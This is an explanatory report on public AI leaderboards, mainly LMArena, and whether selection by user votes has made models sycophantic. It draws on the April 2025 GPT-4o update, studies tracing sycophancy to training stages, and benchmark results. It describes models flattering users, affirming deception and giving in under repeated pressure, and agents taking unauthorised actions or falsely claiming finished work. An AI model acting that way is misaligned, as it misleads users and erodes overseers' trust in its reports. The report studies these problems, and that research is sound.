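These data don't show whether voters have also grown tired of long answers. The log records the length of every answer, so researchers could estimate the length coefficient separately for each month. If it has fallen, models trained to please the voters of 2023 may have learned to write long answers, which later voters reward less.

Arena's operators also change the standard. In May 2026 they began counting votes from ordinary chats, so a model tuned to the earlier mix of prompts now faces a somewhat different test.

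### Whose taste it is

Arena publishes little about its voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that the votes released for April to July 2025 include no demographic data, which leaves the language of the prompt as the only clue to who was voting. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), the release has 126 language labels. The most common were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Polish was not among the top seven languages by votes in the 2023–24 log, so the mix of voters probably changed within about a year.

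The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, so a few enthusiasts have a disproportionate influence. Arena classifies only about a third of prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level.

Scale AI publishes more about its users, but they aren't typical of the public either. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% have been to university. Only 12.4% of their prompts involve coding, compared with about 30% on Arena in mid-2025. The two companies classified prompts differently, but a gap that large suggests their rankings reward somewhat different abilities.

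*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Arena data with two other collections of human judgments, MultiPref and PRISM, and found that most traits of an answer had a similar effect on people's choices in all three. But unlike people in the other two collections, Arena's voters didn't favor polite answers. They also showed little or no preference for answers that were less harmful or raised ethical considerations. Some of the differences may come from the questions, since PRISM focuses on topics involving values, where politeness probably matters more than it does in a request for code.

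Of voters' demographic traits, age seems to affect their preferences most. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain to judge 28 models, and found that a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another. A polling company with too many young respondents would give the older ones more weight. Nobody can make that adjustment with Arena's published votes, because they don't include the voters' ages.

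### Is presentation part of the answer?

One defense of the votes is that clear presentation is part of a good answer. A numbered list helps someone with a broken boiler find the next step quickly, and a correct answer is of little use to a reader who can't follow it. On this view, the uncorrected score may be the better guide for people who read answers in a chat window, while the corrected score suits a programmer whose software strips out the formatting.

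Some evidence suggests that people reward the presentation they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) compared what people said about AI answers with how they rated them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. A single length coefficient for all voters hides this difference and can penalise a detailed answer that the voter wanted.

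The same study also gives critics some support. Ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with text-based measures of the qualities the survey had asked about. Chen could therefore infer little from people's stated priorities about which concrete features they would reward.

Presentation improves an answer if it helps people understand or use it, but a preference vote doesn't measure whether it does. Votes for longer answers are the hardest to defend, because an Arena visitor can be impressed by 600 words without having to find the one fact in them that someone using the answer at work would need.

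### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could take questions with known answers and write four replies to each: correct and plain, correct and polished, wrong and plain, wrong and polished. The two correct replies would contain the same facts, and the two wrong ones the same error. Each participant would see a randomly chosen pair and vote as on Arena. Because the researchers would control the style, the results would not be skewed by the fact that better models tend to write longer answers.

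Suppose a polished reply beats a plain one 62% of the time when both are correct, and a correct reply beats a wrong one 70% of the time when both are equally polished. If the two effects are independent, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a plain correct reply will beat a polished wrong one about 59% of the time. If it wins only 45%, polish is hiding errors as well as pleasing voters. A thousand votes on each pairing would measure the win rates to within about 3 percentage points.

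Other participants would read one reply and use it to answer questions or complete a task. If the polished version helped them do this faster or more accurately, part of its advantage with voters would be real quality, which style control should leave in the score. If they liked it better but performed no better with it, style control would be justified in removing that advantage. Researchers could test length the same way, with one longer version that adds useful explanation and another that adds only padding.

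Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to find out whether voters are becoming more demanding or more observant. Wu and Aji did part of this in *Style Over Substance*. They gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and found a bias in how these judges rated factual errors. Arena could hardly run the full experiment on its ordinary visitors, since it would have to give wrong answers to people with real questions. Paid participants would avoid that problem, but they might read less carefully than someone who needs the answer.

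## Whether selection by user preference has made models sycophantic

Critics of user votes argue that selecting models by user preference has made them sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Sycophancy worries these critics most because flattery can persuade someone to act on a bad plan, whereas padding wastes a reader's time.

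Selection by user preference can have made models sycophantic only if people prefer at least some sycophantic answers. Their preferences must also affect the models, either through training or through a company's choice of which version to release, and competition must push other developers the same way. For public leaderboards to have contributed, they must have an effect beyond that of the private feedback companies already collect. There is good evidence that people like some flattery and that this preference once helped a bad update reach hundreds of millions of users, but the evidence that leaderboards have contributed is much thinner.

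Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement", in which a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Many other studies use broader definitions, so their percentages aren't comparable with this paper's.

### Do people prefer to hear that they are right?

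The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic collection in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being picked. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be picked.

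Sharma and colleagues then wrote answers to people who held one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between an answer that argued persuasively for the mistake and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but did so less often for harder misconceptions. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the experiment tested whether people can spot a plausible falsehood more than whether they like being told they are right.

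Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, came closer to answering the second question. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did (for example, about 60 times in 100 instead of 40), even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants talked to a model about a conflict from their own lives.

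Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Yet talking to it made them less inclined to act prosocially. This matters for selection because companies can easily measure ratings and return visits, but they have no data on whether a user made up with someone after a quarrel.

Existing collections of votes show a weaker preference. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that the preferred answers were more emotionally validating and more indirect in their language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, which is probably the more harmful habit. (In 99 of these cases, the preferences came from a dataset labelled by a language model.)

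Bhattacharjee and colleagues reanalysed the Anthropic collection with a grader that also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. For inappropriate agreement, the gap was much smaller (8.8% against 6.4%), and in Community Alignment, a collection of judgments by people in five countries, it was almost zero (6.6% against 6.5%). Much of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable preference for models that agree when the user's claim deserves it. The rest seems to depend on who is judging and what the organisers ask them to do.

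### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score their answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

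A modest change in the weights is enough to switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points. If the split is 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and in A/B tests with a small group of users. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it.

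The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and usage data to change the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

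The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, and tests of intelligence and safety narrowed them to a handful. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

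The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, but OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than it has described.

HH is a real example of the correlated response described in the example of ten chatbot variants. OpenAI picked the version that users liked best, and in doing so also selected for flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version restored in the rollback, was also sycophantic, and that Sam Altman had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. A company has to release or reject a whole version, so an unwanted trait can survive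 because of the useful traits that accompany it.

OpenAI also trained on user signals other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposts a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues about a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Pre-release versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals improved little in science or reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. According to the Journal, this reliance on user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

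This is strong evidence that user preferences can change a model through both training and release decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed. Fortune (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the update's hidden instructions included one to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI first changed those instructions to fix the problem, so they may have contributed too.

### Models that were sycophantic before anyone voted

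The GPT-4o story suggests that a model starts out honest and learns flattery from its users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

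Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. After the preceding stage, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, the three models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the opinion test, where 50% would be neutral, the models sided with the user more than 70% of the time even before either stage. One model's largest increase on that test came after preference training, when it trained on tasks with checkable answers.

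The dataset results support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues found the internal pattern of activity that accompanied sycophantic answers in each model and measured how strongly the training material triggered it. The four datasets with the strongest effect all consisted of example answers rather than preferences. The training material also contained 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preferences. Within the preference data, however, the chosen answers triggered the pattern more than the rejected ones in all three models, so the preferences also pushed slightly towards sycophancy.

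The main weakness of this study is that many of the example answers came from larger models that had been through preference training. A small model could therefore inherit sycophancy from a commercial chatbot's users without learning directly from their votes. Filtering may not prevent this. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which carefully filtered training data still produced sycophantic models.

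Earlier results from Anthropic were also mixed. Sharma and colleagues studied the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds increased, but sycophancy was already present at the start. The preference model also rewarded accuracy, so stronger selection could increase or decrease sycophancy.

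Automatic judges can make models sycophantic without any users being involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. The difference in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and a random set had effects in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

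Memory is another cause of sycophancy. When the same researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, all 14 models they tested gave inappropriate agreement more often, by an average of 7 percentage points. For GPT-4o Mini, the increase was 21 points. The models were the same with and without the profile, so selection can't directly explain the increase, although a company may offer personalisation because users like it.

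This evidence doesn't rule out preference signals as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Most of a model's sycophancy may come from its earlier training, but a badly weighted user signal can still make the model much more sycophantic within one update.

### Have other developers followed?

In 2023, before the GPT-4o episode, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. But finding sycophancy at several companies isn't evidence that competition spread it, since they also trained their models with similar methods and text.

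If competition were steadily spreading sycophancy, newer models should be worse and the companies should be growing more alike. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to tempt a model into inappropriate agreement. In one, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic, with three days left before the deadline. Five pairs of older and newer models allow a rough comparison over time:

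| Developer | Older model | Inappropriate agreement | Newer model | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 28.4% | GPT-5.2 | 5.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 41.1% | GPT-5 Mini | 14.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.4% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 29.0% | Llama 4 Maverick | 21.2% |

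These are averages over users who were more and less open to disagreement. The rate fell in every pair, and the differences between companies remained very large. Competition therefore hasn't made sycophancy rise everywhere, at least on this kind of test, though it may have slowed the decline.

The latest models do considerably worse when the user keeps pushing. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model play a user through five messages, reacting to each reply and pressing for a particular answer. They tested eight 2026 models on 390 such conversations. The criteria for failure included the tested model giving in without good reason, praising the user too much or burying an important objection.

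Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, 26.2%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 42.3%, GLM 5.3 at 55.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 64.4%. Five of the eight models failed about half or more of the conversations. By elimination, these probably included Claude Fable 5.1, although the Claude 4.6 models had hardly ever failed the single-message test. In 94% of the cited failures, the problem appeared after the first reply, where a single-reply test can't detect it.

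These rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet sycophancy, because the researchers built each scenario twice and, where possible, kept a version that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. The higher figures also don't mean that sycophancy increased between the two studies, because the tests and definitions differ. Results can also depend on how people reach a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer chat apps with the programming interfaces that researchers often use.

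Developers can already reduce sycophancy substantially. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. A company that leaves its model more sycophantic than this is choosing to, though it may have a good reason. With the same instruction, Gemini ignored or misrepresented users' feelings in 41.8% of a separate set of conversations, up from 5.5%.

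### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. One wrote to Altman that such strong bonds with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". According to the Journal, the protests led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

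By October, OpenAI was letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". That month its head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he declared a "Code Orange" and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In the spring, OpenAI had declared a code orange for the opposite reason, to deal with sycophancy, which had publicly embarrassed the company. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. How far the chatbot caused these crises is disputed. But the lawsuits give every developer a reason to avoid excessive validation, and user votes would not have given them one.

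OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. If OpenAI had used such a test to reject every version above some level of sycophancy, HH might never have reached the A/B test. Users would still have favoured the most flattering of the remaining versions, but that version would have been less extreme.

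The protesters were a vocal minority among hundreds of millions of users, and some may have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its flattery. A company can at least partly separate the two. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a third set of instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With these instructions, Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 8.2%, and it was no colder than before. The researchers had tuned the instructions to their own test, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

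### What Arena added

Surge AI says the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's pursuit of Arena rank was "a major driver" of the sycophancy crisis, but the Journal article doesn't say that. As evidence, Surge quotes a December 2025 memo in which Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". The memo came more than seven months after the April update, so it can't explain why OpenAI released HH.

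The Journal's reporting supports a weaker claim, that Arena was one of the places where OpenAI's engineers saw the success with users that encouraged them to keep training on user signals. OpenAI paid close attention to Arena, and when it entered an early GPT-4o anonymously, voters liked it far more than the company expected. GPT-4o then reached first place with a record score. But the engineers also saw success in ChatGPT's growing number of daily users, which OpenAI could follow without any leaderboard. The Journal doesn't report what they would have done if Arena hadn't existed.

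Altman's memo is better evidence about later models. In it, he made "better use of user signals" OpenAI's first priority and gave a top Arena rank as an example of the result. By then OpenAI believed it had dealt with the worst effects of these signals, and it says it balances them against expert review.

Arena's own votes do favour sycophancy, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, graded 12,759 Arena examples in which the user had made some kind of claim. Their grader, a language model, had matched human judgments about 92% of the time on nearly 400 test examples. In the table, the last column covers only battles in which the two answers differed on the trait:

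| Trait of an answer | Only or mainly in the winner | Only or mainly in the loser | Win rate of answers with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed more with the user | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Agreed when it should not have | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Contradicted the user when it should not have | 2.2% | 6.3% | 26% |

Voters punished unwarranted contradiction much more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. If these win rates reflect cause and effect, a model that started agreeing inappropriately in one battle in five, against rivals that didn't, would raise its overall win rate from 50% to about 51%. That is roughly 7 Arena points, less than a developer can gain by luck from testing ten identical copies of a model. The advantage could still accumulate if developers repeatedly selected for it.

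Voters also favored agreement much more in some cases than the average suggests. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim in Arena, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer led by 2.3 points for the same kind of claim. Arena's margin in favor of agreement also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. But when users made an invalid claim and seemed open to correction, Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact margins are uncertain.

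These figures are observational. If stronger models win more battles and agree less, the raw win rates understate voters' preference for agreement. Part of the advantage of agreeable answers comes from length if those answers are also longer. Style control could remove the effect of length, but it has no variable for whether an answer tells users they are right.

The study examined votes but didn't train any model on them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether training on Arena votes, or choosing the variant that Arena voters prefer, makes a model more sycophantic. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick's eagerness to please suggests this could happen, but its long, cheerful answers don't show that it agreed with false claims more often than the released version.

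### Experiments that could settle it

Maverick would be the easiest model to start with. Researchers could give the released version the prompts from the experimental version's published battles. Graders who don't know which version wrote each answer could then rate both sets for inappropriate agreement. A clear difference would show that a variant customised for Arena was more sycophantic, but not which part of Meta's tuning was responsible.

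To find out whether Arena makes models any more sycophantic than private feedback already does, someone would have to train copies of the same base model on equal amounts of different data: Arena votes, a company's own side-by-side votes, a mixture of the two, and expert judgments. If the copy trained on Arena votes were no more sycophantic than the one trained on the company's votes, and the mixture were no worse than either, then the sycophancy would come from user preferences in general rather than from Arena. With the 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, the test could detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two copies. It would also need longer conversations, because those are where the latest models fail.

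Release decisions require a different comparison, which only a developer can make. For each launch, OpenAI could measure the sycophancy of every finished candidate, then record which won on Arena and which won its private A/B test. If the same version usually won both, Arena would have made little difference to the choice. If Arena's winner were regularly the more sycophantic of the two, and OpenAI released that one, this would support Surge's accusation with evidence that the Journal article doesn't provide.

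## Whether better ranking rules would change what is selected

Reformers blame particular rules for making public rankings misleading, and think better rules can bring scores closer to quality. Sceptics expect any prominent ranking to mislead eventually, because developers will keep looking for the easiest way to raise their scores. Surge AI holds both views. It writes that "whatever the leaderboard measures is what the models become" and offers Antidote as a better measure, but asks developers not to optimise for it blindly.

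A new ranking rule can make a leaderboard more accurate without changing which models developers build and release. If Arena had published the scores of all 27 private variants that Meta tested before Llama 4, readers would have known how Meta chose its entry, but Meta would still have known which variant voters liked best and could still have entered it.

### Arena and the five recommendations

In 2025, Singh and colleagues called for five changes to Arena. The table compares them with Arena's policy in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

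| Recommended change | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Not adopted: Arena sends the results of unreleased models to the developer, which can also withdraw a model during its test |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time per developer | Not adopted: developers may test several variants if Arena has the capacity |
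| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the lowest 30% of each | Not adopted: Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or worse than cheaper ones |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted in that form: public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
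| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena also planned a remedy in its 2025 reply. It would mark a new model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had another 2,000 votes. The rule Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 instead labels scores "preliminary" and covers every model that began as an anonymous entry, so a developer can't avoid the label by testing fewer variants. But the rule replaces the 2,000 votes with "enough fresh votes" and doesn't require Arena to drop the votes from the private test. Arena can also now list a model after 1,000 votes instead of 2,000, which raises the typical random error from about 8 points to 11.

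Arena can exclude early votes. In July 2026 it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason. For every model tested privately before release, it could count only votes cast from the release date onwards.

Arena's rule against another Llama 4 affair is stricter. In the April 2025 statement that Willison quotes, Arena promised to change its policies to prevent such confusion from recurring. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model. Under this rule, the experimental Maverick would have lost its second place.

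Arena has changed less about which models get the most battles. In April 2026, an earlier text of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed selecting new and leading models more often as an example of its adjustments. The October text omits this example, but the practice may continue. Arena reweights the votes so that showing a model more often doesn't bias its score. But each extra battle produces a conversation, and Arena gives developers the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. Only a fifth of battles must be between public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80%.

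The changes that Arena adopted mostly improve labelling. A cap on private variants would do more to limit selection by Arena's voters, because they would have fewer variants to choose between and developers would receive less data. But a developer limited to three variants at a time could still test 27 in nine rounds. A company with its own chatbot could also use its customers' votes to choose which three to enter, so the same kind of selection would continue in private.

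### The Ladder

In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a different remedy for repeated testing. Their rule applies to contests in which people submit many entries to the same hidden test. The organiser chooses a step size, η. If a new entry's score exceeds the published best by more than η, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the entrant sees only the old best score.

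With a step of one percentage point, five successive entries might go like this:

| Entry | Score on the hidden test | Published best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 72% |
| 4 | 72.7% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 73% |

The second entrant learns nothing from a half-point gain, which might have been luck. But a later entry that builds on that gain can still clear the step.

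Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the published best score very probably stays close to the true accuracy of the best entry so far. For k entries and n test questions, the error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

even if entrants use every published score to design their next attempt. For 5,000 entries and 50,000 questions, this comes to about 7 points, ignoring constants. The worst case without the Ladder was about 32 points. The proof works because a score that rises in steps of one point can rise at most 100 times. Entrants therefore see few different histories of feedback, and the organiser can allow for every entry they might have built in response.

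The rule defeats the trick of combining thousands of coin-flip entries. On 50,000 yes-or-no questions, a set of coin flips has to beat 50% by about 4.5 standard deviations to clear a one-point step. The chance that at least one of 5,000 sets will do so is about 2%, so the competitor almost never learns which sets to reverse.

However, the Ladder protects only the accuracy of the best score. It can't separate two entries half a point apart, and it doesn't help if the answers have leaked or the test rewards the wrong thing.

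Arena could adapt the idea by telling developers a private variant's score only if it beat their previous best by, say, 20 points. Small gains from one more heading or a slightly warmer tone would then usually bring no feedback. This would change selection as well as reporting, because developers would find it much harder to learn from votes which stylistic changes help. It would also withhold information that developers want and Arena has an interest in selling. Arena has been making feedback faster. In July 2026, it introduced AutoEval, which predicts a model's rating before enough people have voted. If developers can use such predictions on private variants, each extra attempt will cost them less.

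### Hidden tests and limits on entries

Keeping part of a test hidden until the end works well for contests with a closing date, like those on Kaggle. But language-model benchmarks have no closing date, and every test of a closed model reveals the hidden questions to its developer. The organiser therefore has to keep writing new questions, or the hidden part gradually stops being hidden.

Limiting the number of entries helps too. By the worst-case formula for ordinary leaderboards, cutting entries from 5,000 to 50 reduces the possible error on 50,000 questions from 32 points to about 3. But organisers can enforce a limit only if they know who is entering. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet challenge announced that a team from Baidu had used about 30 accounts to submit some 200 entries in under six months, although the limit was two a week. A limit is also useless when the questions are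 public, because developers can test as many variants as they like themselves.

### Adding facts to the votes

Hidden tests and limits can't correct a voter who prefers a confident mistake. In July 2026, Arena therefore introduced a ranking that combines votes with automatic fact-checking. It takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into separate claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual contest. The result is a fraction of a win,

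y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)),

where a and b are the two averages and T controls how quickly a larger gap becomes a clear win. Arena chose T so that these results vary about as much as human votes do.

It then looks for the Bradley–Terry scores that minimise

(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the fact checks,

plus a small stabilising term. The default w is 25%. Suppose one model wins 60% of the votes against another but only 40% of the factual contests. If each misfit is an average over battles, the combined win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, and the lead shrinks from 70 points to 35. To cancel the lead completely, the rival would have to win 80% of the factual contests.

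Arena checked more than 2 million claims and judged 87% of those on its text ranking to be true. Factual accuracy correlated positively but only weakly with voters' preferences. This supports the critics' view that selecting for votes does little to select for accuracy, and it means that measuring accuracy adds information. Giving accuracy more weight moved most of OpenAI's models up the ranking and moved Anthropic's down or left them in place. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were still more accurate than their successors.

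The new measure has weaknesses that developers could exploit. An answer with one false claim among five averages 80% if the checker is certain of each verdict. Adding 15 obvious truths raises the average to 95%, but the false claim remains and the reader has more text to read. A model can also avoid making checkable claims, since Arena counts an answer without any as a tie against a truthful answer and a win against a false one. Arena relies on voters to punish evasive models, which is sensible, but the same voters like padding. Arena also warns in a help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, that the checks are "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful.

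At launch, readers had to switch on Arena's combined ranking. A developer seeking publicity will still optimize mainly for the default ranking, so the combined ranking probably has little effect on what developers select.

### Scoring what agents do

Arena can examine the actions of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, as well as users' opinions of them. Arena's *Product Changelog* announced an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, based on three faults in real use: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion (claiming to have finished work that the agent didn't do). OpenAI's models led the preliminary table, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

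Real sessions are harder to prepare for than fixed questions, and falsely claiming success is a more serious fault than using too many bullet points. But an agent can avoid unauthorised actions by attempting less, so a useful index also has to count the work the agent completes.

Arena replaced two of its other agent measures within months, on 30 September and 12 October 2026, because they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Its steerability score recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. The other score measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed computer command, so it ignored sessions without failures.

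Reformers can point out that Arena found both faults, explained them and recalculated the scores. Sceptics can reply that the faults show how easily a measure that sounds reasonable can reward the wrong model. The revised command score relies on a language model as judge, and Arena has found that such judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That bias may matter less when deciding whether a command failed than when choosing the better essay, but Arena should still disclose which company's model is judging.

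### Rankings with different raters

SEAL Showdown takes its votes from users of Scale AI's own chat application. Because the company knows these users' ages and education, it can check whose tastes a score reflects. In the March 2026 table, GPT-5.2's chat model and Gemini 3 Flash shared first place, and three other models shared third. Shared places show the uncertainty better than a strict order would.

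For Antidote, Surge asks its expert raters which answer they would still be glad to have got a month later. The raters judge new answers to questions from their own past, so they often know how things turned out. In one case, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience checked the citations in an answer about dopamine and found real papers that had nothing to do with its claims. A casual voter would probably have missed this. But nobody has had the new answers for a month, so Antidote measures informed predictions of usefulness. Surge also asks its raters to judge taste, and they may share a preference that developers could learn to satisfy.

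Scale AI and Surge both sell services to developers they might rank. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Surge advertises the reinforcement-learning work it did on one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. If the people who grade for a ranking also produce training data, a customer can train its model on their tastes before they grade it, even if they grade honestly.

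### Who pays for Arena

Arena has grown from a university project into a heavily funded company. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a $600 million valuation. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that it raised a further $200 million later that year, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

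It earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos announced that annualised revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in December 2025. The Next Web points out that this revenue depends on usage and isn't recurring, so a few dissatisfied laboratories could reduce it quickly. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), buyers get their results with samples of the underlying user feedback.

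There is no proof that Arena has bent its rules for large customers, but it has a conflict of interest even without favouritism. A developer that pays for detailed feedback from Arena's voters learns what they like and can use that knowledge to raise its public score. A poorer rival is ranked by the same rules but gets less help preparing.

*Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, from the investment research firm Sacra, makes the case for trusting Arena. The paid service uses the same voting system as the public ranking, so any suspicion of favouritism would damage the product customers buy. The incentive is real, but credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate, had a similar one before the 2008 financial crisis and still issued badly inflated ratings.

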